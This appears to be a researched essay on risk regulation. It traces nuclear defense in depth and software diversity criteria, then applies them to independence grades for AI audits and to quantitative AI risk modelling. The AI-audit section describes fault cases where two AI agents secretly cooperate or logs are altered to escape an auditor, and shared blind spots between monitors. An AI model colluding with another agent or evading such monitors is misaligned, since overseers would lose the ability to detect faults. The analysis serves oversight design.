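Sorensen and his co-authors offered the NRC two options. It could adopt the rationalist view throughout, or it could be structuralist about a plant's main lines of defense and rationalist about the details. They recommended the second option as a practical compromise because it required less change to existing regulation.

Under the compromise, regulators would set separate goals for preventing core damage and for limiting radioactive releases, so an owner could not omit protection against releases just because prevention was excellent. The NRC could also set goals for individual safety systems, and how far down it set them would be a matter of policy. Below that level, analysts would add layers of defense only where the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) was weak.

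The committee illustrated the lower level with fires that damage the cables of redundant systems. Analysts know roughly how often fires happen in nuclear plants. They multiply that rate by the share of fires large enough to do damage and by the share of those that start in a critical place, but both shares are largely guesses. If a plant has one fire every ten years, 1 in 10 fires is large enough, and 1 in 100 of those starts in a critical place, the result is one damaging fire per 10,000 years. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of three, the answer could be anywhere from one in about 1,100 years to one in 90,000. The committee would therefore require strict controls and regular inspections in critical places without waiting for a better estimate.

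Smoke was a simpler case because the fire models left it out. The committee suggested that regulators might require barriers to keep smoke away from sensitive equipment. Nobody could calculate how much the barriers would reduce the risk, so an owner would comply simply by installing them.

The authors still thought that the fully rationalist option would "ultimately provide the strongest theoretical foundation" for regulation. They expected to move toward it once PRA could deal adequately with most of the important ways an accident can develop. That condition is demanding, and the Fukushima accident later showed that some analyses were far from meeting it.

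### Why a low figure doesn't settle a request

The NRC had already put defense in depth first. Its 1995 policy statement called for wider use of PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as methods and data allowed, but in a way that "supports the NRC's traditional defense-in-depth philosophy."

Three years later, the agency explained how this would work when an owner wants to change an approved plant. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions*, known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, has five principles. The change must comply with existing regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption or a new rule. It must be consistent with defense in depth, keep sufficient safety margins and add little or no risk. The owner must also monitor the change's effects.

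Only the principle about added risk comes with numerical guidelines:

| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | NRC's usual response |
| --- | --- |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not consider the change |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it if the plant's total is below about 1 in 10,000 |
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers it, unless the total may be well above 1 in 10,000 |

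For large early releases, all the figures are ten times lower.

Suppose an owner wants more time to repair an emergency diesel generator, and the PRA shows that this would raise the core damage frequency by 5 in 10 million per year. Another owner wants to remove one of a plant's two kinds of backup power, and that plant's PRA shows the same increase because the remaining kind is very reliable. Both requests meet the numerical guidelines. But the second would leave the plant exposed to any single event that disables all its remaining backup power, and PRAs often estimate the risk of such failures poorly. The NRC could therefore approve the first request and refuse the second.

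The guide relies mostly on the difference between two calculations for the same plant, because an error in both may largely cancel out. The NRC's 1979 instructions to its staff similarly favored comparisons over absolute figures.

Defense in depth was harder to apply consistently. When the NRC (2018) issued the guide's third revision, it said it had added guidance on defense in depth so that people would interpret the idea the same way. The committee had complained of arbitrary appeals to the idea almost 20 years earlier.

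According to the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1285*, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, worried instead that the draft's list of factors might be too prescriptive. It pointed out that the NRC's commissioners had decided in 2016 against formal criteria for adequate defense in depth. Both complaints are reasonable. An official can block a change for almost any reason if nobody writes the factors down, but reviewers may treat every factor as compulsory once it is on a list.

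### The 2026 rule for new reactors

The NRC wrote its older licensing rules mainly for reactors cooled by ordinary water. Its *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), usually called Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026, and gives applicants a voluntary alternative that can cover other designs. In *Navigating Nuclear*, Campbell (2026) describes probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) as largely a supplement under the older rules but central to Part 53, where it helps determine which equipment counts as safety-related and how a plant plans for emergencies and attacks.

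Part 53 does not set a numerical limit on overall risk. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* (2026) requires applicants to use comprehensive measures of risk and to meet objectives that the NRC finds acceptable. Applicants may propose their own objectives or use the health objectives associated with the NRC's 1986 safety goals. For a person near the plant, those correspond to a yearly risk of about one in two million of dying soon after an accident and one in 500,000 of later dying of cancer. The final rule also allows other systematic ways of evaluating risk in place of a probabilistic risk assessment.

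Part 53 is stricter about layers of defense. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense in depth* (2026), a safety analysis may not rely exclusively on one design feature, human action or program, "no matter how robust." This rule covers events from ordinary disturbances to very unlikely accidents, but not "design-basis accidents," a separate category that applicants analyze under conservative assumptions. The definition of defense in depth reproduced by the legal database Lexaris calls for at least two independent and redundant layers.

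The older rules have no general section on defense in depth because they name specific layers for water-cooled reactors. Part 53 gives designers much more freedom, and the NRC feared that without a general requirement, someone might propose a reactor with measures to prevent accidents but none to limit their harm.

The section on defense in depth does not mention a containment building. A designer could offer other barriers, such as fuel designed to contain its own radiation, but could not rely on the fuel alone, no matter how low the estimated risk was.

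Engineers now rely more on calculation to design and classify a plant, but the NRC declined to write a numerical limit into the rule. Applicants no longer have to provide every layer the older rules specified, but they must still provide more than one. This is close to the compromise that Sorensen and his co-authors recommended in 1999.

A weaker form of the committee's sliding scale also remains. The NRC agreed with two industry groups that the margin between a plant's calculated risk and its objective can help determine how rigorous the analysis must be and which safety features the plant needs.

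### Who objected to Part 53

The NRC (2026) replied to 915 comments on the draft. The Nuclear Energy Institute had asked it to delete the section on defense in depth, arguing that a rule should specify an outcome and leave the means to the applicant. The NRC refused but added the word "exclusively" to the ban on relying on a single feature, which it said matched its original intention. A design can therefore depend on one valve in a particular accident, as long as the overall safety case does not depend on that valve.

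The Stakeholder Consensus Working Group made the rationalist objection that the ban applies even if the applicant has dealt with every uncertainty the section lists, so the second layer may have nothing to compensate for. The NRC replied that the requirement was more flexible than the older rules and similar to international standards. That reply fairly defends the rule's practicality, but it does not explain why one layer could never be enough. A better answer would be that an applicant can deal only with the uncertainties it knows about.

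The Union of Concerned Scientists supported the ban and wanted to extend it to design-basis accidents, because these are more likely than the events it covers, but the NRC declined to do so. The group also thought that leaving the measure of overall risk so open would make it harder to ensure that new reactors are as safe as existing ones.

Other commenters disagreed about the numbers. One wanted an "actual number set" for acceptable risk, and another wanted the health objectives in the rule. A third thought the objectives were already entering by a "back-door," because the commissioners had told staff to remove them from an earlier draft but the NRC still recommended them as one acceptable choice. A fourth doubted that an applicant could invent a new risk measure and get it approved within one license application, because the existing measures had taken years to develop.

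The NRC replied that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough." It also had a technical reason not to rely on core damage frequency, which may be meaningless for some new designs because their fuel is already molten. But without a common figure, two applicants may have to meet different standards, and the public will find it harder to tell whether the NRC has lowered its standards over time.

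The NRC also refused to let applicants rely only on deliberately pessimistic analysis. Such an analysis can show that a plant stays within a limit but can hide which dangers matter most. For example, a pump might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and a valve a 1 in 10 chance. If an analyst assumes both will fail, the results give no reason to fix the valve first.

### The 2025 order and the NRC's reviewers

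Part 53 came out during a much larger overhaul. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)* lists deadlines of nine months for proposed rules and 18 months for final ones.

The main proposal on reactor licensing came out on July 1, 2026, more than four months late. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the 553-page proposal contains 17 measures, including risk-informed alternatives to some long-standing prescriptive requirements. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal would "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism." He expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Unlike Part 53, this package would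 also change the rules for plants already running.

One of the delays the committee complained about in 1999 has ended for some new reactors. In June 2026 the NRC endorsed a risk-informed method for deciding which changes an owner can make without prior approval (NRC, 2026). It is meant for plants licensed under a particular process for reactors not cooled by ordinary water.

In October the NRC finalized a rule that lets companies support their commercial reactor license applications with data from reactors demonstrated for the Department of Energy or the military. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* lists the Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy agencies in Oregon and New York among the skeptics. Opponents warned that some of the data could be classified, which would limit civilian oversight. They also warned that the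 DOE and military programs may use different risk thresholds and containment practices. The NRC answered that it would still review every application independently and that applicants must meet the same standards as before.

Whether the agency can do so depends partly on its staff. The White House's budget proposal for 2027 would cut nearly 200 full-time positions, and the agency was already losing people faster than usual. Bradley Crowell, one of the commissioners, told Congress in May that it had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks." A flexible rule probably needs more experienced staff than a prescriptive one. An inspector can check whether a plant has the containment a regulation requires, but it takes an experienced reviewer to judge whether an unfamiliar set of barriers is as good, or whether an applicant's own measure of risk leaves something out.

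The advisory committee may also have less influence than before. A commenter on the draft of Part 53 had suggested that the NRC set up a group of experts to look for accidents that everyone else had missed. In March 2026 the NRC replied that the committee would review new reactor applications and could point out overlooked accidents. The NRC narrowed the committee's role in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026), but the article has only one sentence on this and doesn't explain what changed. If the committee now reviews fewer designs, the NRC has weakened the safeguard it cited eight months earlier. Sorensen and his co-authors wrote that both schools ultimately depend on "knowledgeable people discussing the risks and uncertainties."

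## Diversity criteria and the evidence behind them

The advisory committee's 1999 list of delays included software-based control systems. Reactor owners wanted to replace analog safety equipment with computers, and the NRC had to decide whether one software error could disable several safety systems. It required owners to show that the systems differed in ways that made a shared failure unlikely, but did not require them to estimate the probability of such an error. Researchers have now proposed a similar approach for audits of AI.

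### Why the NRC did not ask for a software failure rate

Analog equipment usually fails through slow processes such as corrosion. Wyman and Johnson, in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, note that hardware failures with a shared cause often happen at different times, which gives staff a chance to notice the first one. Software doesn't wear out, but if four computers run the same faulty program, an input that triggers the error in one can trigger it in all four at once. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* warns that such software errors could defeat hardware redundancy.

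Nobody can confirm a very low software failure rate by testing. To support a claim of less than one failure in a billion hours at 95% confidence, one computer would have to run for about 340,000 years without a failure. Writing a second program doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that at such low failure rates, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

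In 1994 the NRC published a procedure, known as NUREG/CR-6303, that works without a software failure rate. Preckshot, in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, describes it roughly as follows:

1. Divide the safety system into blocks, such as single computers, whose internal failures should not spread to other blocks.
2. Decide which blocks differ enough from one another, and treat the rest as identical.
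3. Assume that all identical blocks fail at once, in the most harmful credible way, during each disturbance or accident in the plant's safety analysis.
4. Check, with realistic assumptions, whether the remaining equipment and the operators can keep radiation doses within a limit. The limit for ordinary disturbances is a tenth of the limit for accidents.

If the plant fails the check, the owner has to correct the weakness or document a reason for leaving it. The analyst does not have to list the possible software errors, a task Preckshot considered impossible "on any relevant human time scale."

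The second step still requires a judgment about probability. Blocks count as identical unless a shared failure is acceptably unlikely, and the analyst must judge this from the blocks' differences.

### Six kinds of difference

Preckshot sorted the differences into six kinds and ranked the examples of each kind by how much they help.

| Kind of diversity | Strongest difference listed | Weakest difference listed |
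| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Different technologies, such as analog and digital | Different arrangement of components |
| Equipment | Different manufacturers with fundamentally different designs | Different versions of one design |
| Functional | Different physical mechanisms, such as inserting control rods and adding boron | Different response times |
| Human | Different companies | Different testers or installers |
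| Signal | Different quantities, measured through different physical effects | The same quantity, measured by a second set of similar sensors |
| Software | Different algorithms and program structure | Different programming languages |

An analog system easily counts as different from a digital one. Two digital systems from different manufacturers must also differ in either their software or both their functions and their signals. If one developer built both systems on similar equipment, they probably need different software and either different functions or different signals.

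Preckshot also explained that products from two manufacturers may be less different than they appear, because both may use the same chips or even buy the same circuit board and put their own labels on it. Hiring a second company with little nuclear experience may guarantee diversity but also introduce basic errors that an experienced company would avoid. Preckshot considered human diversity the hardest kind to assess.

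The same procedure would work for the three AI oversight bodies. An assessor could treat the developer's training records as one block, assume they are wrong wherever anyone uses them, and ask which body could still find the danger. An evaluator that tests the model's behavior might find it.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Preckshot cited an experiment that had already given reason to doubt human diversity. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities separately write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

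Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 such tests, roughly a tenth as many.

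Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than others. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed on all of the same inputs. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together. Another Irvine program failed 260 times, but never on the same input as any Virginia program. Nobody could have predicted from the programmers' universities which pairs would fail together.

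The programs ranged from 327 to 1,004 lines of code, but about half of the faults affected more than one of them. For example, several students checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several mistakes that others also made.

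A second program still makes failure less likely if either program alone can trigger the safe response. An average program failed on about 700 of the million tests, while an average pair failed together on about 13, a reduction by a factor of about 54. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been almost 2,000.

The experiment used students, one fairly small program and random inputs, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. They recommended delaying use of the technique where lives depend on it, but thought that using more versions might still achieve the required reliability. Supporters of the technique criticized the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

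Another objection to writing several versions was the cost. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. But if one model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### Why hard problems defeat separate reviewers

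Programs can fail together without sharing any code, because some inputs are harder than others. The students named similar parts of the problem as the most difficult. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation in 1985 that also applies to oversight bodies.

Let h be the chance that a reviewer misses a particular danger. It is high for hard dangers and low for easy ones. Suppose that two reviewers find the same dangers hard but otherwise work independently. Averaged over all dangers, the chance that both miss is

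P(both miss) = average of h² = (average of h)² + variance of h

The probability that two reviewers both miss a danger equals the figure for independent reviewers plus the variance in difficulty across dangers. That variance is zero only if every danger is equally hard to catch, so otherwise the two reviewers miss the same danger more often than independence predicts.

Suppose that one danger in five is hard to detect, and that each of three bodies independently misses half of the hard ones and none of the others. Each body then misses 10% of dangers, as in the earlier examples. But all three miss the same danger in 0.2 × 0.5³, or 2.5%, of cases, which is 25 times the 0.1% expected if their misses were independent across all dangers. This would be true even if the three had different owners, staff and software.

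If the reviewers use different methods, they may find different dangers hard to detect. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance. If it is negative, the two reviewers miss fewer dangers together than independent reviewers would.

This is the best argument for diversity criteria. An assessor should care less about whether two bodies have different names or owners than about whether a danger that is hard for one to handle is easier for the other.

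### A score for "how much is enough"

NUREG/CR-6303 did not specify how many differences a safety system needs. The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems*, published in 2010 as NUREG/CR-7007, reported that owners had found the procedure difficult to apply. In their analyses, owners typically concluded that human diversity was the least likely kind to cause trouble with the regulator, although Preckshot had called it the hardest to assess.

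The 2010 study, mostly by researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, turned the list into a score. It split equipment diversity in two, which made seven kinds of diversity with 25 possible differences in total. Within each kind, the weights follow Preckshot's ranking, so if there are three differences, their weights are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6.

Each kind also has a weight based on how often 15 existing strategies used it. These came from foreign nuclear plants, other industries, research projects and regulators' positions. The formula for most kinds is:

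weight of a kind = total uses / (15 × number of differences a system could use together)

The 15 strategies used the three signal differences 39 times out of a possible 45, so signal diversity has a weight of 39/45, or 0.867. To score a system, an assessor adds up the weights of its differences within each kind of diversity, multiplies each sum by the weight of that kind, adds the results, and multiplies the total by 100. The 15 strategies averaged 271 points, and a new system passes if it scores at least 271.

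None of these weights comes from failure data. The researchers assumed that popular differences are effective, but engineers may also choose a difference because it is cheap or because a regulator has accepted it before.

A criterion's weight can depend more on how the formula counts its options than on how often it was used. Design diversity and manufacturer diversity were each used 15 times, yet design got a weight of 1.0 and manufacturer got 0.25. The formula assumes that a system could use all four manufacturer differences at once, although two pieces of equipment normally have either the same manufacturer or different ones. Choosing a different manufacturer with a fundamentally different design therefore earns 10 points, but it would earn 40 if the researchers had counted manufacturers the way they counted designs.

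The choice of strategies also affected the pass mark. The researchers left out six from NASA and the aviation industry, partly because those systems relied on very careful development instead of diversity. They left out three more that did not use diversity to protect against shared failures. The average therefore measures how much diversity people use when they rely on it, but it can't show whether systems with less diversity fail more often.

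As a check, the researchers scored two backup designs that the NRC had already judged adequate. The designs scored 1.07 and 1.24 times the pass mark, so the score agrees with those judgments. A stronger test would include systems that had suffered shared failures, to see whether they score lower.

The NRC has also given risk assessment some role in these reviews. Its *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), unlike an earlier version, lists risk-assessment specialists among the reviewers.

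### Grading an AI audit from 0 to 3

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, adapted these ideas to AI agents, systems that use tools and act with little supervision. They published the proposal in September 2026 and revised it after others had tested it. It covers human auditors and AI agents that audit other agents. Each audit gets three grades:

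| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who controls the auditor? | The audited agent or its operators | A second team in the same reporting line | A separate organization that the audited party hires and pays | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor, with enforceable access |
| What technology do they share? | The same model, tools and hosting | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | At most a cloud provider | No AI component, and separate access to the data |
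| Who could alter the evidence unnoticed? | The agent itself | The operator or provider | Only a provider that fabricates records before committing them | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

An audit's overall grade is its lowest grade on any criterion. An audit therefore gets a 0 if the auditor uses the same AI model as the audited agent, even if a regulator appointed the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that anyone who wants an undeserved good result needs only one weakness. For example, a dishonest auditor can approve anything, and forged records can hide a problem even from an honest auditor.

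Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated how well a common arrangement would work. A company's internal audit team uses a second AI agent to check the first, and both agents run on the same family of models. Suppose the first agent has missed 1,000 faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of these misses have causes that the second agent shares, so it misses those 900 too. It catches about 99 of the other 100. They also assume that an internal team reports only 60% of what it finds, so the team reports about 59 of the original 1,000 faults, or 5.9%.

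The 90%, the 60%, and each agent's 10% overall miss rate are Ghanem and Al-Bander's assumptions, not measurements. When they varied the first two over ranges they considered reasonable, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out any faults the human team would find by itself. They warn against treating these figures as detection rates for a real system.

The 5.9% applies to two of the four types of fault. Under the model's assumptions, the other two, in which an operator rewrites a log or the two agents secretly cooperate, leave no usable trace in ordinary logs, so the arrangement catches neither, however good the second agent is.

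One of the inputs for other arrangements has some empirical support. An earlier study found that nine AI judges from seven model families together provided only about as much information as two independent judges. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated from this that even auditors using different models might share 46% of their misses. But those judges rated text, and audits may be easy or hard to get right for different reasons.

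In the most useful result, an outside firm that uses the audited agent's own model family catches and reports 8.9% of the faults in its worst category, compared with 51.6% for an internal team with different technology and secure records. Even if the second figure is too high, a company that pays for an outside auditor should ask what tools the auditor will use.

The technology grade can also give too much credit. Under the proposal's definition, a human who repeats a check shares no technology with an AI agent. But the 27 students' programs shared no code either, and some still failed on the same inputs. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that people and AI agents may find the same problems hard, and their list of shared components can't capture this.

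### When two developers share a contractor

Suppose two rival developers hire the same contractor to run cyber tests, and the contractor's test network is accidentally connected to the internet. Models from both developers could then reach the systems of outside companies, even though the developers share no staff, code or training data.

Each developer could truthfully say that a separate organization had tested its model, and each test could get a 2 for control. The grades compare an auditor with the system it audits, so they would not reveal that both developers depend on the same network. A regulator who applied Preckshot's procedure to both developers together would probably discover this, because the regulator would treat the contractor's network as one block and assume that it fails for everyone who uses it.

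### Objections to the criteria

Terms like "independent" and "acceptably low" leave a lot of room for argument. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the British government's 2026 guidance on AI risk calls for testing by people "independent from the AI project team" but doesn't specify how independent. Their own grades are clearer but still leave gaps. Britain's AI Security Institute is separate from the developers and doesn't work for them as a paid auditor, which suggests a 3 for control. But a 3 also requires enforceable access, and the institute has depended on developers' cooperation. It doesn't fit the description of a 2 either, so one assessor might give it a 2 and another a 3.

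Assessors who use the grades may at least know what they disagree about, while two people who estimate beta factors of 0.1 and 0.5 may not be able to say why they differ. This doesn't show that assessors using the grades would agree more often. The only outside use that Ghanem and Al-Bander report is by a verification company that graded its own records, so there are no second assessor's grades to compare.

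Written criteria also encourage people to collect differences that don't matter. The scoring system is especially open to this because any of the 25 differences adds points. To prevent this, the 2010 guidance calls for designers to justify each difference and make sure that the whole set addresses the failures they have identified.

Even an honest high grade can be misleading. The verification company had to exclude 82 web addresses from its records because it might not have read them completely. In 74 cases, its software had stopped reading at its limit of exactly 8,388,608 bytes. Secure records could prove that nobody had altered such a file, but not that the file was complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require auditors to state separately what each important record covers.

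Criteria also need to specify how much diversity is enough. Under Preckshot's procedure, a plant needs no further diversity if its radiation doses stay within the limit. This works because engineers can calculate a dose. AI regulators have no comparable limit for most dangers, so they would have to set a minimum grade by judgment. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest that high-risk systems should get at least a 2 on all three questions, but they call their minimums placeholders.

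The lowest-grade rule makes it hard to weigh one improvement against another. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, the internal team with different technology fails the high-risk minimum because it gets only a 1 for control. Yet its worst-case detection rate is 51.6%, higher than the 45.8% of an audit that gets a 2 on every criterion. A regulator who applied the minimum strictly would reject the better arrangement. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. Readers could then notice such a case, but the grades alone don't determine which arrangement to choose.

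The diversity criteria also leave out cost. Preckshot postponed deciding whether to fix a weakness until after the analysis, which keeps the budget from influencing what the analyst looks for. But the owner then has to decide whether a second manufacturer is worth the money, and the list of differences doesn't estimate the benefit. Ghanem and Al-Bander's model does estimate benefits, but it leaves out false alarms, so extra auditing never does harm in the model.

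Ghanem and Al-Bander propose testing whether the grades predict anything by planting faults in AI agents and having auditors with different technology grades look for them. Each group would need at least three auditors, because results from two can't distinguish misses caused by shared technology from misses caused by faults that are hard to find. In one comparison, both explanations predict that two auditors miss the same fault 4.9% of the time. The predictions that all nine auditors in a group miss the same fault are 4.6% for shared technology and 0.9% for one version of the other explanation. Adding auditors of the same kind would barely help if shared technology causes the misses, but would help a lot if the faults are just hard to find.

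## Probabilities and verbal ratings in frontier AI risk management

A grade for independence describes an auditor, so frontier developers need another way to judge how dangerous a new model is and whether to release it. They typically use capability thresholds. They write down which abilities would be dangerous, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help, and which safeguards each ability requires. Then they test their models and add the safeguards if a model crosses a threshold.

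Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that capability tests measure only what a model can do. The risk also depends on who would use the ability, against whom, and how much damage would follow. A model that anyone can download is more dangerous than the same model available only to 50 vetted companies, but its test scores are identical. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already emphasizes modeling how an AI system could lead to harm. The systemic risks it covers are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

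Getting from abilities to risk takes probabilities, and the best-known probabilities in this field are also the most disputed.

### Extinction estimates and government policy

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI as Normal Technology that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They did not object to such forecasts as research or as help for private companies. But a government that restricts the release of open AI models, for instance, takes something valuable from people who may not share its fears, so it must be able to explain the probability behind the restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor knew of three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic and thought all three failed in this case.

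An inductive estimate comes from past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the "reference class." Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction by AI, proposed reference classes include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

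A deductive estimate comes from a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin world agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated when human-level AI might arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain, but their estimates don't cover whether people could control it.

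That leaves subjective estimates, which come from the forecaster's judgment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave a figure close to zero. Both groups had months to discuss their reasons and could earn money by persuading one another, but few people changed their minds. Averaging the answers doesn't remove a bias that most forecasters share.

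A good track record could make up for a missing explanation, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can establish such a record for rare events. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and a second knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that the first would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of a better Brier score. Under the logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the first would need about a hundred million.

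These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events below 1%, so a tester who asked only about rare events would need about 1,000 questions. Asking that many is still impossible for human extinction but may be possible for software faults.

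### What a number exposes

Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk," the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe. "Likely" also expresses a probability, though without a number. One reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it.

Forecasters reply more broadly that people who recommend a policy are already judging how likely various outcomes are, and that a number lets others check that judgment for contradictions. For example, a skeptic might put the chance of extinction at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid at 1%, then say that such an attack would raise the chance of extinction to one in 1,000. These estimates can't all be right, because the probability of the attack followed by extinction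 would be 1% × 0.1%, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the skeptic's overall figure for extinction. If the skeptic had said "extremely unlikely," "unlikely" and "more worrying," nobody could have found the contradiction.

Numbers also make forecasters accountable, at least for events that happen soon enough to score. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for AI milestones, such as a model's performance on a test or its effect on jobs. But they warn that forecasters often define milestones narrowly to avoid ambiguity, and a model can then pass an exam without being able to do the work the exam is supposed to represent.

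People can interpret the same published probability differently. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views on AI as techno-optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the term "techno-optimistic" for estimates about a thousand times lower.

### Which objections apply to oversight bodies

Most of these objections apply less strongly to an oversight body's miss probability, because planted flaws provide a reference class and quick results. An extinction forecast must also account for what people will do to prevent extinction, while a miss probability is only the chance that the body fails to find a danger that is present. The objections remain strong for dangers that nobody has thought to plant, and for joint misses, which take hundreds of trials to measure.

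Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that extinction estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety research or forecasting. Miss probabilities may instead be too low, because the developer has an interest in a low figure. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably still ask more of a regulator that wanted to block the release than of the developer, because they put the burden of proof on whoever restricts other people's freedom. But their demand for an explanation applies equally to a developer that cites a low figure as evidence of safety.

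### Six steps from a test score to expected damage

Murray and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, which also scored developers' safety frameworks, try to supply such explanations for smaller harms than extinction. Their method, published in December 2025, has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks, standard categories give 560 combinations, so analysts keep a few that are realistic and representative.
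2. Break each scenario into parts that experts can estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate each part for attackers who make little or no use of AI, from statistics and past cases.
4. Choose measurements that indicate how much an AI could help. These are usually scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks.
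5. Ask experts how each part would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation that repeatedly draws a value for every part from the experts' ranges and calculates the total.

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage. The expected damage is 100 × 20 × 0.02 × $500,000, or $20 million a year. If AI raises each of these four numbers by 50%, the expected damage rises about fivefold, to $101 million. An evaluator who measured only the success rate would see it rise from 2% to 3%.

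A finished model could support a claim such as "if an AI scores above this level, we are 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year." A regulator could compare that estimate with a limit on acceptable harm, which it can't do with the test score alone.

In the fifth step, experts give their estimates separately, then discuss them as a group and revise them. For each part, they state a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies within that range. To check that reviewers were paying attention to the figures, the researchers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer, and noticing false numbers is easier than producing accurate estimates.

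The method also depends on the list of scenarios. Ziosi and colleagues write that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Analysts can allow for missing paths to harm by adding a standard "leak" term to the calculation. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the term's importance but set it to zero for simplicity, so their totals leave out every path that nobody modeled, just as some reactor analyses left out floods.

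### Nine human experts and five simulated ones

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The human experts worked on only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, because it alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, in two rounds.

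For the others, the researchers simulated experts by giving Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different professional profiles and asking for estimates from each. On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower.

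Because the estimates are multiplied together, such differences compound. If the simulated experts had put the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage each 70% lower than the human experts did, the human experts' total would have been about 37 times theirs. The actual gap was smaller, but in some cases the human experts' estimate of how much AI increased the risk was more than ten times the simulated one. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

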